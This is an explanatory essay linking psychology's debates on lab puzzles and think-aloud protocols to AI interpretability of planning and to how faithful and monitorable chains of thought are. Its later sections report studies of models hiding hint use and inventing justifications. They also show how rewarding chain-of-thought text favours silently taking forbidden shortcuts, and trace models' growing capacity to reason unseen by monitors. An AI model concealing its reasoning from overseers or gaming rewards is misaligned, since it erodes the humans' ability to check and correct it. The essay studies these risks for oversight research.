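This gives 40/√1700 = 0.97 in the village and 10/√1700 = 0.24 in the city. A villager who has learned to guess 65 for grey hair and 25 for any other colour is wrong by five years about each neighbour, but by 20 years on average in the city. The villager's method is the same in both places, so no one could have predicted the failure by studying the method alone.

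The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin failed in the same way. The end wall always marked the coin's position in its training levels, but only because the researchers had built them that way.

### Sampling situations as well as people

If a cue's validity varies between environments, experimenters partly determine their results by choosing which situations to test. Brunswik therefore demanded representative design, in which researchers sample situations from the ones they want their conclusion to cover. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) gives the underlying rule that researchers may generalize "only to those circumstances or objects that have been sampled".

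Psychologists already followed this rule for the people they studied but ignored it for everything else, which Brunswik called a double standard. Hammond gives the example of research on how accurately people judge one another's character. Experimenters would have as many as several hundred observers judge a single person and then draw conclusions about how well people judge people, although adding observers could not make up for having only one person to judge.

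Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated their main analysis on several networks, but all of them played Sokoban, so the repetition doesn't show whether the findings hold for other tasks.

Sampling situations is harder than sampling people, because it requires a theory of which features matter. Psychologists of the 1930s ran rats through mazes in which one path always led to food and the other never did. Brunswik thought these mazes left out uncertainty, since a path in nature leads to food only with some probability. In an experiment published in 1939, he showed that uncertain rewards affected how rats learned a maze. According to Hammond, the leading learning theorists ignored or rejected the result, and their theories later faded because they had so little bearing on animals in natural environments. Hammond advocated Brunswik's ideas, and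 those theories had other problems too. But the complaint about mazes also applies to Sokoban, where a push always moves the box exactly one square and the box then stays there.

Experimental psychologists had two main objections to representative design. Some said that nobody could sample situations in practice. Hammond replied that recordings were making it easier, for instance by letting researchers replay old radar images to weather forecasters. Sampling is even easier with AI agents, because developers can log everything an agent reads and run the model on it again. Other psychologists said they did not want to generalize beyond the laboratory, only to test a hypothesis under the conditions it called for. Hammond considered that disagreement an impasse.

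### How "ecological validity" came to mean "lifelike"

Most psychologists now use Brunswik's term "ecological validity" to describe experiments that resemble everyday life. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) traces how the term moved away from its original meaning, a correlation between a cue and a fact. Ulric Neisser, a founder of cognitive psychology, used it in 1976 to warn that an artificial situation might differ from the everyday world "in crucial ways". Others then applied it to stimuli, tasks, settings, theories and data. Some proposed rating each part of an experiment by how natural and how complex it is.

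Holleman and colleagues reject this use of "ecological validity" because the term has no agreed definition, and because critics can dismiss almost any experiment as lacking it without saying what is wrong with the experiment. They also doubt that "the real world" is a single thing that experiments could resemble. For example, a laboratory room is a good place to study how young children behave somewhere strange, but not how they behave at home. Holleman and colleagues want researchers to name the particular context they are interested in.

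Hammond is harsher and calls the "real world" an absurd concept. He also finds it ironic that psychologists who had dismissed representative design were now demanding something close to it under the wrong name.

In AI research too, a lifelike task may not represent the work an agent is given. Fixing bugs in public software projects is obviously more lifelike than pushing boxes around a grid. But if the bugs come with ready-made tests and most of the agent's requests don't, the bugs may be a poor sample of its work. Judging this requires a description of the requests the benchmark was meant to represent, which the label "realistic" doesn't provide.

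### Twenty questions with nature

Newell (1973), a founder of puzzle research, made one of the best-known attacks on laboratory psychology a year after *Human Problem Solving* was published. *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* lists 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether people process information serially or in parallel. Newell admired the experiments but did not believe that another thirty years of them would add up to a theory of the mind.

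Newell thought the main difficulty was that one person can do the same task by radically different methods, depending on their goal, what they already know and small details of the task. He therefore told experimenters never to average over methods. If ten people each learn a rule suddenly, one on the first trial, another on the second, and so on, the group's average score rises by 10 percentage points per trial, although nobody learned gradually.

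Averages can mislead in interpretability too. The network relies on one attention head in some of Jenner and colleagues' chess puzzles, but Cruz found that it hardly relies on that head in others, so an average over all the puzzles combines two different kinds of case.

Newell also complained that psychologists described the parts of a process but left out the control structure, which determines when each part runs. Without it, they could always rescue an explanation by supposing that the person did the task another way. Someone who finds a planning mechanism in a large model also has to explain when the mechanism runs, since the model may use it for some requests and not others.

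Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models that carry out the whole task, study one complex task until they understood all of it, or write a single program that performs many small tasks. He suggested chess as the complex task, and if anyone asked why, he answered "Why not?" So he objected to fragmentary research but accepted artificial tasks. The work on the Sokoban network meets much of this objection, since it follows one system on one task from the picture of the board to the next move. It does not help with premise 5 because, as Newell acknowledged, even a complete account of chess would leave out important mental activities.

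### Arithmetic at the stall and on paper

Other critics did object to the tasks. Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, recount how Neisser opened a 1978 conference by rebuking psychologists for their "thundering silence" on ordinary questions, such as why people forget appointments.

The anthropologist Jean Lave made a related argument about problem solving in *Cognition in Practice* (1988). In a typical puzzle experiment, the experimenter defines the problem and its correct solution in advance, and the participant has to accept both. Lave argued that people in daily life help to shape their problems and use their surroundings to solve them. In one example, a man on a diet needed three quarters of two thirds of a cup of cottage cheese. Without working out that 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, he filled a measuring cup to two thirds, tipped the cheese onto a board, patted it into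 a circle, marked a cross on it and removed one quarter. Shoppers in Lave's research got 98 per cent of their arithmetic right in the supermarket and 59 per cent on a written test.

In a closer comparison in 1985, Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann studied five children aged 9 to 15 who sold food on the streets of Recife, Brazil. Posing as customers, the researchers asked 63 questions about prices and change, and the children answered 98.2 per cent correctly. When the children were later given problems based on the same numbers and operations, they solved 73.7 per cent of the word problems and 36.8 per cent of the bare sums.

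The children's explanations suggest they used different methods at the stall and on paper. A 12-year-old selling coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each worked out the price of four by starting with 105, the price of three, and adding the rest to get 140. Given 35 × 4 on paper, the same child multiplied 4 by 5 to get 20, carried the 2, added it to the 3 and multiplied the result by 4, getting 200. A psychologist who saw only the written work would have concluded that the child could not do the multiplication, and would have missed the method that worked at the stall.

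The sample was tiny, but the gap is too wide to blame on a few unlucky answers. The written test also came second, so practice should have raised those scores.

In 1986, Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker studied racetrack regulars to find out whether a standard IQ test predicts complex reasoning outside the test. They compared 14 men who were expert at predicting the odds on horses with 16 who were not. The men set odds for 50 pairs of horses, and the experts' answers fitted a rule that combined many facts about a horse, with the weight of one fact depending on others. Both groups had average IQs of about 100, and IQ did not predict who used this rule. But with only 30 men, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relation.

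Dietrich Dörner and colleagues found a similar lack of correlation in a much more complicated task. In research published in 1983, 48 participants each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a small computer-simulated town with more than a thousand interconnected variables. Intelligence test scores hardly predicted how well the town did. Later evidence has weakened this result. In 2015, Matthias Stadler and colleagues combined many studies of complex simulated problems and found an average correlation with intelligence of 0.43, which is substantial but accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in performance.

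These studies leave open the possibility that some puzzle results hold outside the laboratory. The street vendors matter most for premise 5 because they used different methods for the same arithmetic in different settings. A language model that solves a grid maze by one method may likewise use another when the same search for a route comes up within a larger job.

### Recognition in place of search

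By the late 1970s, many psychologists had switched from puzzles to problems in physics, medical diagnosis and programming. According to VanLehn, a typical experiment gave the same problems to experts and novices and compared what they said while thinking aloud. Researchers expected experts to recognise a familiar type of problem, retrieve a template for its solution and fill it in. They expected that novices would have to search for a solution, as people do with puzzles.

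Several well-known results fit this idea. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds. A master could then put back about 16 pieces from memory, while a beginner could put back about four. The master's advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were placed at random, so it came from recognising patterns rather than from a better general memory. In physics, novices tended to work backward from the quantity the question asked for to the given facts, while experts on routine problems usually worked forward from the facts.

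However, the evidence about how experts solve problems was weaker than the evidence about how people solve puzzles. Newell pointed out that remembering chess positions doesn't explain why masters choose better moves, and that someone would have to build a program with that kind of memory and see whether it played like a master. VanLehn wrote in 1988 that psychologists had not modeled the steps and timing of experts as closely as those of people solving puzzles. VanLehn also thought that the final explanation of an expert's knowledge would have to come from a theory of how the expert learned it.

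A frontier model's training history raises a serious problem for generalizing from planning in puzzles. The model has trained on an enormous amount of code, so when it fixes a common bug, it may simply recognise the fix. It could then have a search mechanism that it doesn't use for that job.

Training doesn't always replace search with recognition, though. The Sokoban network had two billion steps of practice and still builds its plans piece by piece, probably because every level has a new layout and moving one wall can ruin a remembered solution. A long programming job probably includes both standard fixes that the model recognises and unfamiliar combinations that it has to work out. If so, interpretability researchers should find that altering a representation of a later action changes the agent's behaviour more on the unfamiliar steps.

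### The defence of artificial experiments

Defenders of laboratory research replied that the critics had misunderstood the purpose of many experiments. In the 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*, the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that researchers often aren't trying to predict life outside the laboratory. They may want to know whether something can happen at all, or to test a theory about what should happen under special conditions. In those cases, the experiment doesn't need external validity, meaning that its findings don't have to hold for other people, tasks and settings.

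Mook's best example is Harry Harlow's research on infant monkeys. Harlow gave them artificial mothers, made of wire or covered in cloth, unlike anything a monkey would meet in the wild. The monkeys preferred the cloth mother even when the wire one supplied the milk, which contradicted the theory that infants love their mothers because mothers relieve hunger. That theory was supposed to apply to all infant monkeys, so it had to apply to Harlow's too.

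Sokoban is just as suitable for refuting a general claim, such as the claim that training by reward alone can never produce a network that plans. But Mook's defence does not extend to the claim that frontier models plan by the same mechanism. Harlow could use strange conditions because the theory he was testing applied to them, whereas no theory under test implies that a Sokoban network and a coding agent must work alike.

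Banaji and Crowder went further than Mook and argued that artificial methods are often the best way to reach conclusions that generalize. They treated how lifelike a method is and how general its results are as separate questions. In one lifelike study, a woman who had toured Scandinavia by bicycle recalled how often 27 kinds of event had happened on the trip. She did better than people who had not been there, which Banaji and Crowder thought revealed very little about memory. A study of real traffic accidents could use only 13 of 500 cases, and nobody knew what the drivers and witnesses had seen. Real situations also differ from one another, so results from one accident need not apply to another.

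Their best example of a laboratory finding that did hold in the field started with word lists. Alan Baddeley and colleagues had found that people remember fewer words if the words take longer to say. Two other researchers noticed that digit names take longer to say in Welsh than in English. They predicted that Welsh schoolchildren would score lower on the part of an intelligence test that requires repeating digits, but not on other parts, and field tests confirmed this.

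The laboratory task was highly artificial, but the finding carried over because Baddeley and colleagues had identified what memory for words depended on. To apply it to the schoolchildren, researchers needed to know how long the children took to say the digits, and could ignore the many other differences between a classroom and a laboratory. Premise 5 requires this kind of evidence. But the researchers still had to test the children, and Banaji and Crowder themselves say that psychologists must check such applications "assiduously".

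### Laboratory and field results compared

Some psychologists have counted how often laboratory results held up elsewhere. The largest such count, Mitchell's *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012), extends a 1999 comparison by Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman. Anderson and his colleagues compared 38 pairs of average effects, each with one effect from laboratory studies and one from field studies of the same question. They found a correlation of 0.73 between the laboratory and field effects, and concluded that psychologists were generally discovering truths in the laboratory.

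Mitchell collected 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of earlier ones. The overall correlation was almost the same, at 0.71 after the removal of one outlier, but it varied widely between fields:

| Field | Pairs | Correlation between laboratory and field effects |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial and organizational psychology | 72 | 0.89 |
| Personality | 22 | 0.83 |
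| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 |
| Human experimental psychology | 5 | 0.61 |

Excluding industrial and organizational psychology, which studies people at work, lowered the overall correlation to 0.55. Human experimental psychology is the field in this table closest to puzzle research, but its five pairs are far too few for a reliable estimate.

Laboratory estimates can also be far off even when they correlate highly with field results. If three laboratory effects are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the field effects are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the correlation is perfect, although every laboratory estimate is too low by 0.2. In Mitchell's data, laboratory and field effects were equally large on average, but the differences between them had a standard deviation of 0.18, slightly more than the average effect of 0.17. In 30 of 215 cases (14 per cent), the field effect was in the opposite direction.

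Large effects held up best, with only 2.6 per cent changing direction, compared with 22.7 per cent of small ones. Social psychologists studied more small effects, which partly explains their worse record. Mitchell suggests that differences in method also contributed. He says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* that psychologists who study work tend to recreate features of the workplace, while social psychologists more often try to produce the same thoughts and feelings with different stimuli. He concludes that external validity has to be judged "finding by finding, setting by setting".

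These figures refute the blanket claim that laboratory results are useless outside the laboratory. They give less support to generalizing from toy planning tasks. Each pair compares people in both settings, on a question that researchers had studied often enough to combine the results. Mitchell also compared effect sizes, and two settings can produce equal effects by different mechanisms. Interpretability has no comparable collection of mechanisms that researchers have tested first in a toy task and then in an agent's ordinary work, so no one can yet say how often such findings typically generalize.

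### What the planning mechanisms depend on

Toy planning tasks differ from an agent's work in many ways, but only some of the differences matter to premise 5. The table covers six of them, using a programming job as the example of agent work.

| | Toy planning task | Programming job | Do known planning mechanisms depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | The whole board or tree is visible | The agent has to open files and run tests to find things out | Yes, in the Sokoban and tree networks |
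| Given goal | The target is marked | The agent may have to work out what would satisfy the request | Yes, where paths start from the goal |
| Few actions | Four moves in Sokoban | Almost any command or edit | Yes in Sokoban, less so in chess |
| No prior knowledge | A few rules are enough | The job requires knowledge of languages, libraries and conventions | The Sokoban kernels need simple effects that are the same everywhere |
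| One aim | Solve the level, preferably quickly | Fix the bug, break nothing else and stay within permissions | Probably, in Sokoban |
| No other people | Boxes move only when pushed | Colleagues edit the same files and users change their minds | Partly; chess look-ahead copes with an opponent |

The Sokoban network sees the whole board, and the networks that find paths through trees receive every link at the start. The Sokoban network starts a backward path at each target it detects, so it can't start one at a target outside the picture. An agent with a partial view also needs actions whose only purpose is to find something out, such as rerunning a failing test to see whether it fails again. Nothing in the Sokoban network's kernels corresponds to such actions. When the Sokoban player walks in circles, the network gains time to compute but learns nothing new about the board.

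In both Sokoban and the trees, the mechanism works backward from a goal that the input marks clearly. If the goal takes shape only during the work, as in Simon's account of the architect, the mechanism at first has nothing to work backward from. It might still work for subgoals that become definite along the way, such as making a particular test pass. Look-ahead in the chess network seems to depend less on a marked goal, since researchers found it by tracing the influence of a later move, and a chess position doesn't mark the square where the game will end.

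Sokoban has only four actions. The Sokoban network has separate channels for pushes in each direction, and these suppress one another where routes compete. This would not work for an agent that can type any command, because it would need a channel for every possible command. But look-ahead in general is not limited to four actions, since chess positions commonly offer dozens of legal moves.

**Prior knowledge.** The kernels can store the effect of a push in a small table of weights because a push has the same effect anywhere on the board. The effects of editing a program don't follow such a simple rule. Changing one line may do nothing, or it may break a feature in a distant file that relies on it. Language models that plan ahead to write "an" before "accountant" use knowledge from outside the prompt, but only to choose a word.

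The Sokoban network has only one aim. Its mechanism might easily accommodate a firm prohibition, since a forbidden square could send back negative values just as a wall does. A trade-off would be much harder, because an agent that balances a quick fix against a small risk of breaking something has to compare the value of the alternatives, whereas the Sokoban network tends to take whichever route connects first.

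Box-pushing puzzles leave out other people, and a plan for the next fifty moves is useful only if nobody else moves the boxes. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a game like Pac-Man, where ghosts also move, and look-ahead in chess includes the opponent's reply. But ghosts and chess opponents follow fixed rules and always oppose the player. A colleague may help, misunderstand or change the request, and the agent can ask them questions.

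By this accounting, the detailed Sokoban mechanism fails premise 5 for most agent work because it needs a complete map, a marked goal and simple local effects. The more general idea, that a system represents a later action and uses it to choose the present one, requires far less. It still holds when the system has dozens of possible actions instead of four, and when it faces an opponent instead of a still board. That version of the premise is plausible for agents, but it explains much less about how they plan.

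Researchers could check these dependencies by changing the puzzle. They might train one network on boards that show only the squares near the player, another on boards where boxes occasionally slip, and another on levels with two goals that sometimes conflict, then look for the path channels in each. The features may interact, so researchers would also need to test them in combination, and just six features, each present or absent, make 2⁶ = 64 kinds of task. Testing all 64 would be laborious but possible with small networks, and it would provide evidence about which differences matter.

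### Sampling tasks for interpretability

Modified puzzles can show which conditions a mechanism depends on, but not how often an agent's work meets them. Measuring that would require a representative sample of the work. Researchers would first define the population, for example every decision a particular coding agent made for its users in one month. They would then draw decisions at random, replay them and test whether changing the proposed plan representation changed each action.

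The choice of tasks can matter more than the number of them. Suppose 10 per cent of an agent's decisions are like finding a route and the mechanism determines 90 per cent of these, but only 20 per cent of the rest. Its share of all decisions is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27.

A study that used only route-like tasks would report 90 per cent, and adding thousands more of the same tasks would make that figure more precise but no closer to 27 per cent.

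Existing studies choose tasks for reasons other than how typical they are. Jenner and colleagues chose hard chess puzzles because these were likely to reveal look-ahead. Silva and colleagues came closer to agent work by using runs on software bugs, but those runs came from two benchmarks. Many runs on the same bug also provide less evidence than the same number of runs on different bugs. If researchers counted every step of every run as a separate piece of evidence, they would repeat the double standard Brunswik described.

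Medical researchers have applied representative design to software. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* concerns apps that advise people whether their symptoms need urgent care. It draws test cases from the situations in which people would use the apps, which preserves natural associations, such as the one between age and the risk of certain diseases. If testers varied age and disease independently, they would remove cues that people or apps rely on and could get a misleading estimate of accuracy. *Keep it real* makes the same criticism of conventional experiments in neuroscience, which tend to impose unnatural relationships between the variables they manipulate.

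For questions about goals, however, researchers often need those unnatural relationships. A perfectly representative sample of the original levels could not distinguish the two imaginary Sokoban networks, because in those levels all the targets are red and nothing else is. Telling the networks apart requires a deliberately odd level, such as one with a repainted target. Researchers should therefore use a representative sample to estimate how often an agent uses a mechanism, but make controlled changes to find out what the agent is pursuing.

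Random sampling is also inefficient for rare dangers. If a hazardous situation occurs once in 10,000 decisions, a random sample of 1,000 has only a

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

chance of including even one. Safety researchers would have to include such situations far more often than they occur, then weight each result by

share of that situation in real work / share of that situation in the sample

when they estimate how the agent behaves overall. They can do this only for dangers they already know how to describe, because a situation that nobody has thought of can't be oversampled.

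## Think-aloud protocols and chains of thought

Besides its actions, an agent's log usually contains the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it acts. This text often describes what the model is trying to do. Psychologists who studied puzzle solving got a similar record by asking people to think aloud as they worked. They disagreed for decades about how far to believe what people said, and ran experiments to test it.

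### From remarks to a graph

Newell and Simon treated each remark a person made while thinking aloud as behaviour that a theory had to explain, like a move or a pause. They didn't ask people for theories about their own thinking. VanLehn describes the same approach applied to someone multiplying 135 by 76 in their head. Researchers read the person's remarks as a sequence of actions, since they can observe hardly anything else.

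Newell and Simon split a transcript into short phrases and inferred from each one what the solver knew at that point and which operator came next. They drew the result as a problem behaviour graph. Each box is a state of knowledge, and applying an operator adds a new box to the right. When the solver abandons an approach and goes back to an earlier state, the graph continues on a new row below, starting with a copy of that state's box.

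The protocol of Cathy, the nine-year-old who solved the river puzzle, is short enough to show how this works:

| Cathy's words | Interpretation | Near bank | Far bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Initial state | Large, Medium, Small, boat | Nobody |
| Small and Medium "go across the river" | Medium and Small cross | Large | Medium, Small, boat |
| "I can't do it because someone has to sail the boat back" | Large can't cross yet, so she needs to return the boat | No change | No change |
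| "Small sails the boat back" | Small returns | Large, Small, boat | Medium |
| "lets Large sail the boat back" | Large crosses | Small | Large, Medium, boat |
| "Medium... sails back" | Medium returns | Medium, Small, boat | Large |
| "Medium and small sail back" | Medium and Small cross | Nobody | Large, Medium, Small, boat |

Cathy says "back" for trips in both directions, so a reader has to know where the boat is to tell which trip she means. Her graph has a single row because she never abandons a line. Another solver might imagine sending Large first, then realise that only Large could bring the boat back. That solver's graph would start a second row from a copy of the initial state. Both solvers could end up with the same five crossings, but their graphs would show that they searched differently.

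VanLehn's two rules of thumb, to get the most men across and then the most weight, produce the same trips. Medium and Small together weigh as much as Large, so the number of men determines the first crossing. Small brings the boat back because that leaves 120 pounds across instead of 80, and Medium later brings it back because that leaves 200 instead of 120.

These rules fit every crossing, but Cathy never states either one. VanLehn also assumes that she keeps track only of who is on which bank, because she never mentions the weight on a bank. This treats her silence as evidence, and the second rule can't work without the men's weights. Her words directly support the sequence of states and the need to return the boat, but VanLehn inferred the reasons for her choices from what she did.

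The transcript also records four pauses of three or four seconds, all when the boat is on the wrong bank. These pauses support the interpretation that Cathy was working out a subgoal, and this evidence doesn't depend on her choice of words.

### Hints that people didn't report

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

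Nisbett and Wilson also used a puzzle experiment Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for someone holding one to reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. One solution is to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident and set it swinging. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, yet fewer than a third mentioned the hint afterwards.

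Maier had first shown some people a different hint that he knew was useless, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said that the twirling had helped and that the swinging cord, which had in fact influenced them, had not.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it. In several of their studies, observers who only knew about the situation gave much the same explanations as the people in it. If that were true of all verbal reports, Cathy's protocol would be a plausible story about solving a puzzle.

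### Saying and explaining

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in a 1980 article, *Verbal Reports as Data*, and later in a book, *Protocol Analysis*. They agreed that many reports are unreliable, but blamed the questions. Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked people afterwards why they did something. The shoppers may never have paid attention to the position of the stockings, in which case they would have had nothing to remember and could only guess.

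Ericsson and Simon thought that people could report what was in their attention at the time. Saying aloud a thought that is already in words should hardly affect it. Describing a mental image takes longer, because the person has to find words for it, but the sequence of thoughts should stay the same. Explaining a choice, however, can change how people solve the problem, because it makes them look for reasons they would not otherwise have considered.

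They therefore recommended neutral reminders. Cathy's experimenter mostly said things like "Talk out loud" and "Keep talking", and never asked why she chose a trip. Even a good protocol is incomplete. For example, someone who recognises a face can report the name that came to mind, but not how they recognised it.

Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested the theory in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke while working on a task with people who did the same task in silence. For thinking aloud, the average effect on performance was r = −0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in performance that thinking aloud explains:

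(−0.03)² = 0.0009, or less than a tenth of one per cent.

People who had to describe or explain their thinking performed significantly better than people who stayed silent. Both thinking aloud and explaining tended to slow people down. Ericsson and Simon had predicted this pattern, but it tests only part of their claim. People can reach the same score by different processes, as the monster problems showed, so equal scores don't prove that thinking aloud leaves the process unchanged. An average effect near zero could also hide tasks where thinking aloud hurts performance.

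Thinking aloud may make insight problems harder to solve. In VanLehn's example of an insight problem, people have to mount a candle on a wall using an odd assortment of materials that includes a box of tacks. The crucial step is to see the box as a support that can be tacked to the wall, rather than as a container. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (1993), by Jonathan Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks, reported that people who thought aloud solved fewer insight problems than people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud caused no such loss on problems that people could solve step by step. Schooler had earlier used the name "verbal overshadowing" for a similar effect, in which describing a face made people worse at recognising it.

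The effect on insight has not appeared consistently. Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg found no sign of it in 2004, when they had people think aloud during the candle problem. Still, the 1993 results are a reason not to rely on protocols for every kind of thinking. Protocols work best when someone solves a problem in steps and holds each step in mind, as Cathy did. They are least informative when someone recognizes the solution without working through steps, which may be how experts and frontier models handle much routine work.

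### Is a chain of thought a protocol?

A chain of thought resembles a think-aloud protocol because the model writes it while working, and what it writes can affect its later steps. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this effect by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them. The final answer often changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others, so researchers have to check for each task whether the answer depends on the chain of thought.

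The design of a transformer explains why the text sometimes has to matter. While the model processes a token, information moves only upwards through its layers. The last layer's result can get back to the first layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A model with L layers that writes n tokens before its answer can therefore carry out a chain of at most about

L × (n + 1) steps,

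compared with L steps if it writes nothing. For a model with 100 layers, writing 1,000 tokens raises the limit from 100 to about 100,000. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that long serial reasoning must pass through the chain of thought, which the model uses as a form of working memory. This is close to Ericsson and Simon's picture, in which people say what they are currently holding in mind.

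Chains of thought differ from thinking aloud in how much they affect performance. Speaking barely affected people's scores compared with the silent group, but a reasoning model does far worse on long problems when its chain of thought is switched off. By Fox, Ericsson and Best's test, a chain of thought greatly changes the process, which makes it more like working on paper than like talking.

If a model can't solve a problem without writing, at least some of the reasoning that solves it has to be in the text, which partly helps an observer. But this argument doesn't cover anything the model can work out without writing, and a person's think-aloud protocol has no such sharp division between what needs words and what doesn't.

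**Training.** Nobody rewarded Cathy for what she said. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which reinforces whatever text tends to come before a correct answer, whether or not it describes how the model got there. Rewarding the text itself is riskier. Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns a model 1 point, and a grader deducts 0.5 whenever the chain of thought mentions the shortcut:

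| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Doesn't take the shortcut | 0 |
| Takes it and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Takes it and doesn't mention it | 1 |

This training would favour a model that takes the shortcut silently. OpenAI tries to avoid the problem by not supervising the reasoning, as its chief scientist Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind*. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users mainly to protect the reasoning from this kind of pressure. Anthropic has supervised some models' reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that these errors leave somewhat less reason to trust those models' chains of thought.

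Language models also learn from a lot of text in which people explain themselves to readers, the kind of report Ericsson and Simon trusted least. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared remarks real students made while solving problems with remarks a model generated for the same points. The model's remarks were too coherent, verbose and confident. The model was imitating students rather than solving problems for itself, but the result is still a reason not to take fluent, orderly reasoning as a sign of an accurate protocol, especially as Cathy's protocol was full of pauses and unfinished sentences.

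### Hints that models didn't report

Miles Turpin and colleagues applied the logic of the stocking study to language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several worked multiple-choice questions, then a new one to answer. In the biased version, the correct option in every worked question was (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and accuracy on a set of 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for answers that followed the bias, and only one mentioned the pattern.

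The models also made up reasons. In one question, a model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting from outside the eighteen was plausible. Without the bias, it explained that the phrase refers to the 18-yard box and judged the sentence plausible. With the bias, it said the phrase probably came from another sport and judged the sentence implausible. Like the people who credited Maier's twirling weight, the model gave a reason that sounded relevant but did not explain why its answer changed.

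Those models are now very old, and developers had not trained them to reason at length. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two later models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. They looked at cases where the hint changed the answer to the hinted option, and calculated

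share reported = changed answers whose reasoning mentions using the hint / all changed answers,

with a correction for answers that would have changed by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Brevity wasn't the cause, since Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left out the hint (2,064 tokens) than when they mentioned it (1,439).

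In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer that matched a hint. The model learned to do so more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of its chains of thought. Someone who read only the text would have thought the model was trying to answer correctly.

Following a hint is easy enough, however, that a model can do it without writing anything down. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made hints harder to use, so that a model had to work something out before a hint helped. The models' reasoning then generally showed that they were using the hint. This fits the argument from the transformer's design, and it means Chen and colleagues' percentages shouldn't be applied to long or difficult reasoning.

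Researchers can sometimes catch an invented explanation by looking inside the model. In 2025 Anthropic asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, in a prompt where the user claimed to have got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. The cosine is about 0.76, so the correct answer is 3. The researchers traced the computation inside the model and found that Claude had made up the 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4, although its written steps went from 0.8 to 4.

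### More reasoning without writing

How useful a chain of thought is depends on how much the model needs it, and that has been changing quickly. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that models with longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. It also reported that monitors, which are usually other AI models that read the record and look for particular behaviour, did far worse if they saw only a model's actions and final outputs.

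To find out how much models can do without writing, Ward, Gould and Woodruff, with colleagues, report in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on tests of 14 models on 43 benchmarks. They made each model answer without any chain of thought and compared its success with the time a person would need. Their method amounts to fitting a curve of the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

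where t is the human time, k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019. The estimate is rough, because the 95 per cent interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days and a Claude model estimated the human times for some benchmarks. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for complex, long-term scheming. They expect models to reach about 25 minutes by 2030.

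GPT-6 Astra may have got there in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics without written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the earlier rate, a rise of that size would have taken

log₂(30.9 / 3.6) × 373 days ≈ 1,157 days,

or more than three years. AISI warns that Astra may have met some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. Competition mathematics is also only one of the subjects that Ward and colleagues tested, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. Even if the true figure were half as large, the increase would be unusually fast.

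Astra also writes less when it doesn't have to. OpenAI found that Astra's chains of thought reveal less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because they are shorter and less informative. When it compared chains of equal length, most of the difference disappeared, though some tests still showed a decline. AISI found Astra's reasoning generally understandable but more compressed, with more unclear phrases. Anthropic similarly found Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier Claude models.

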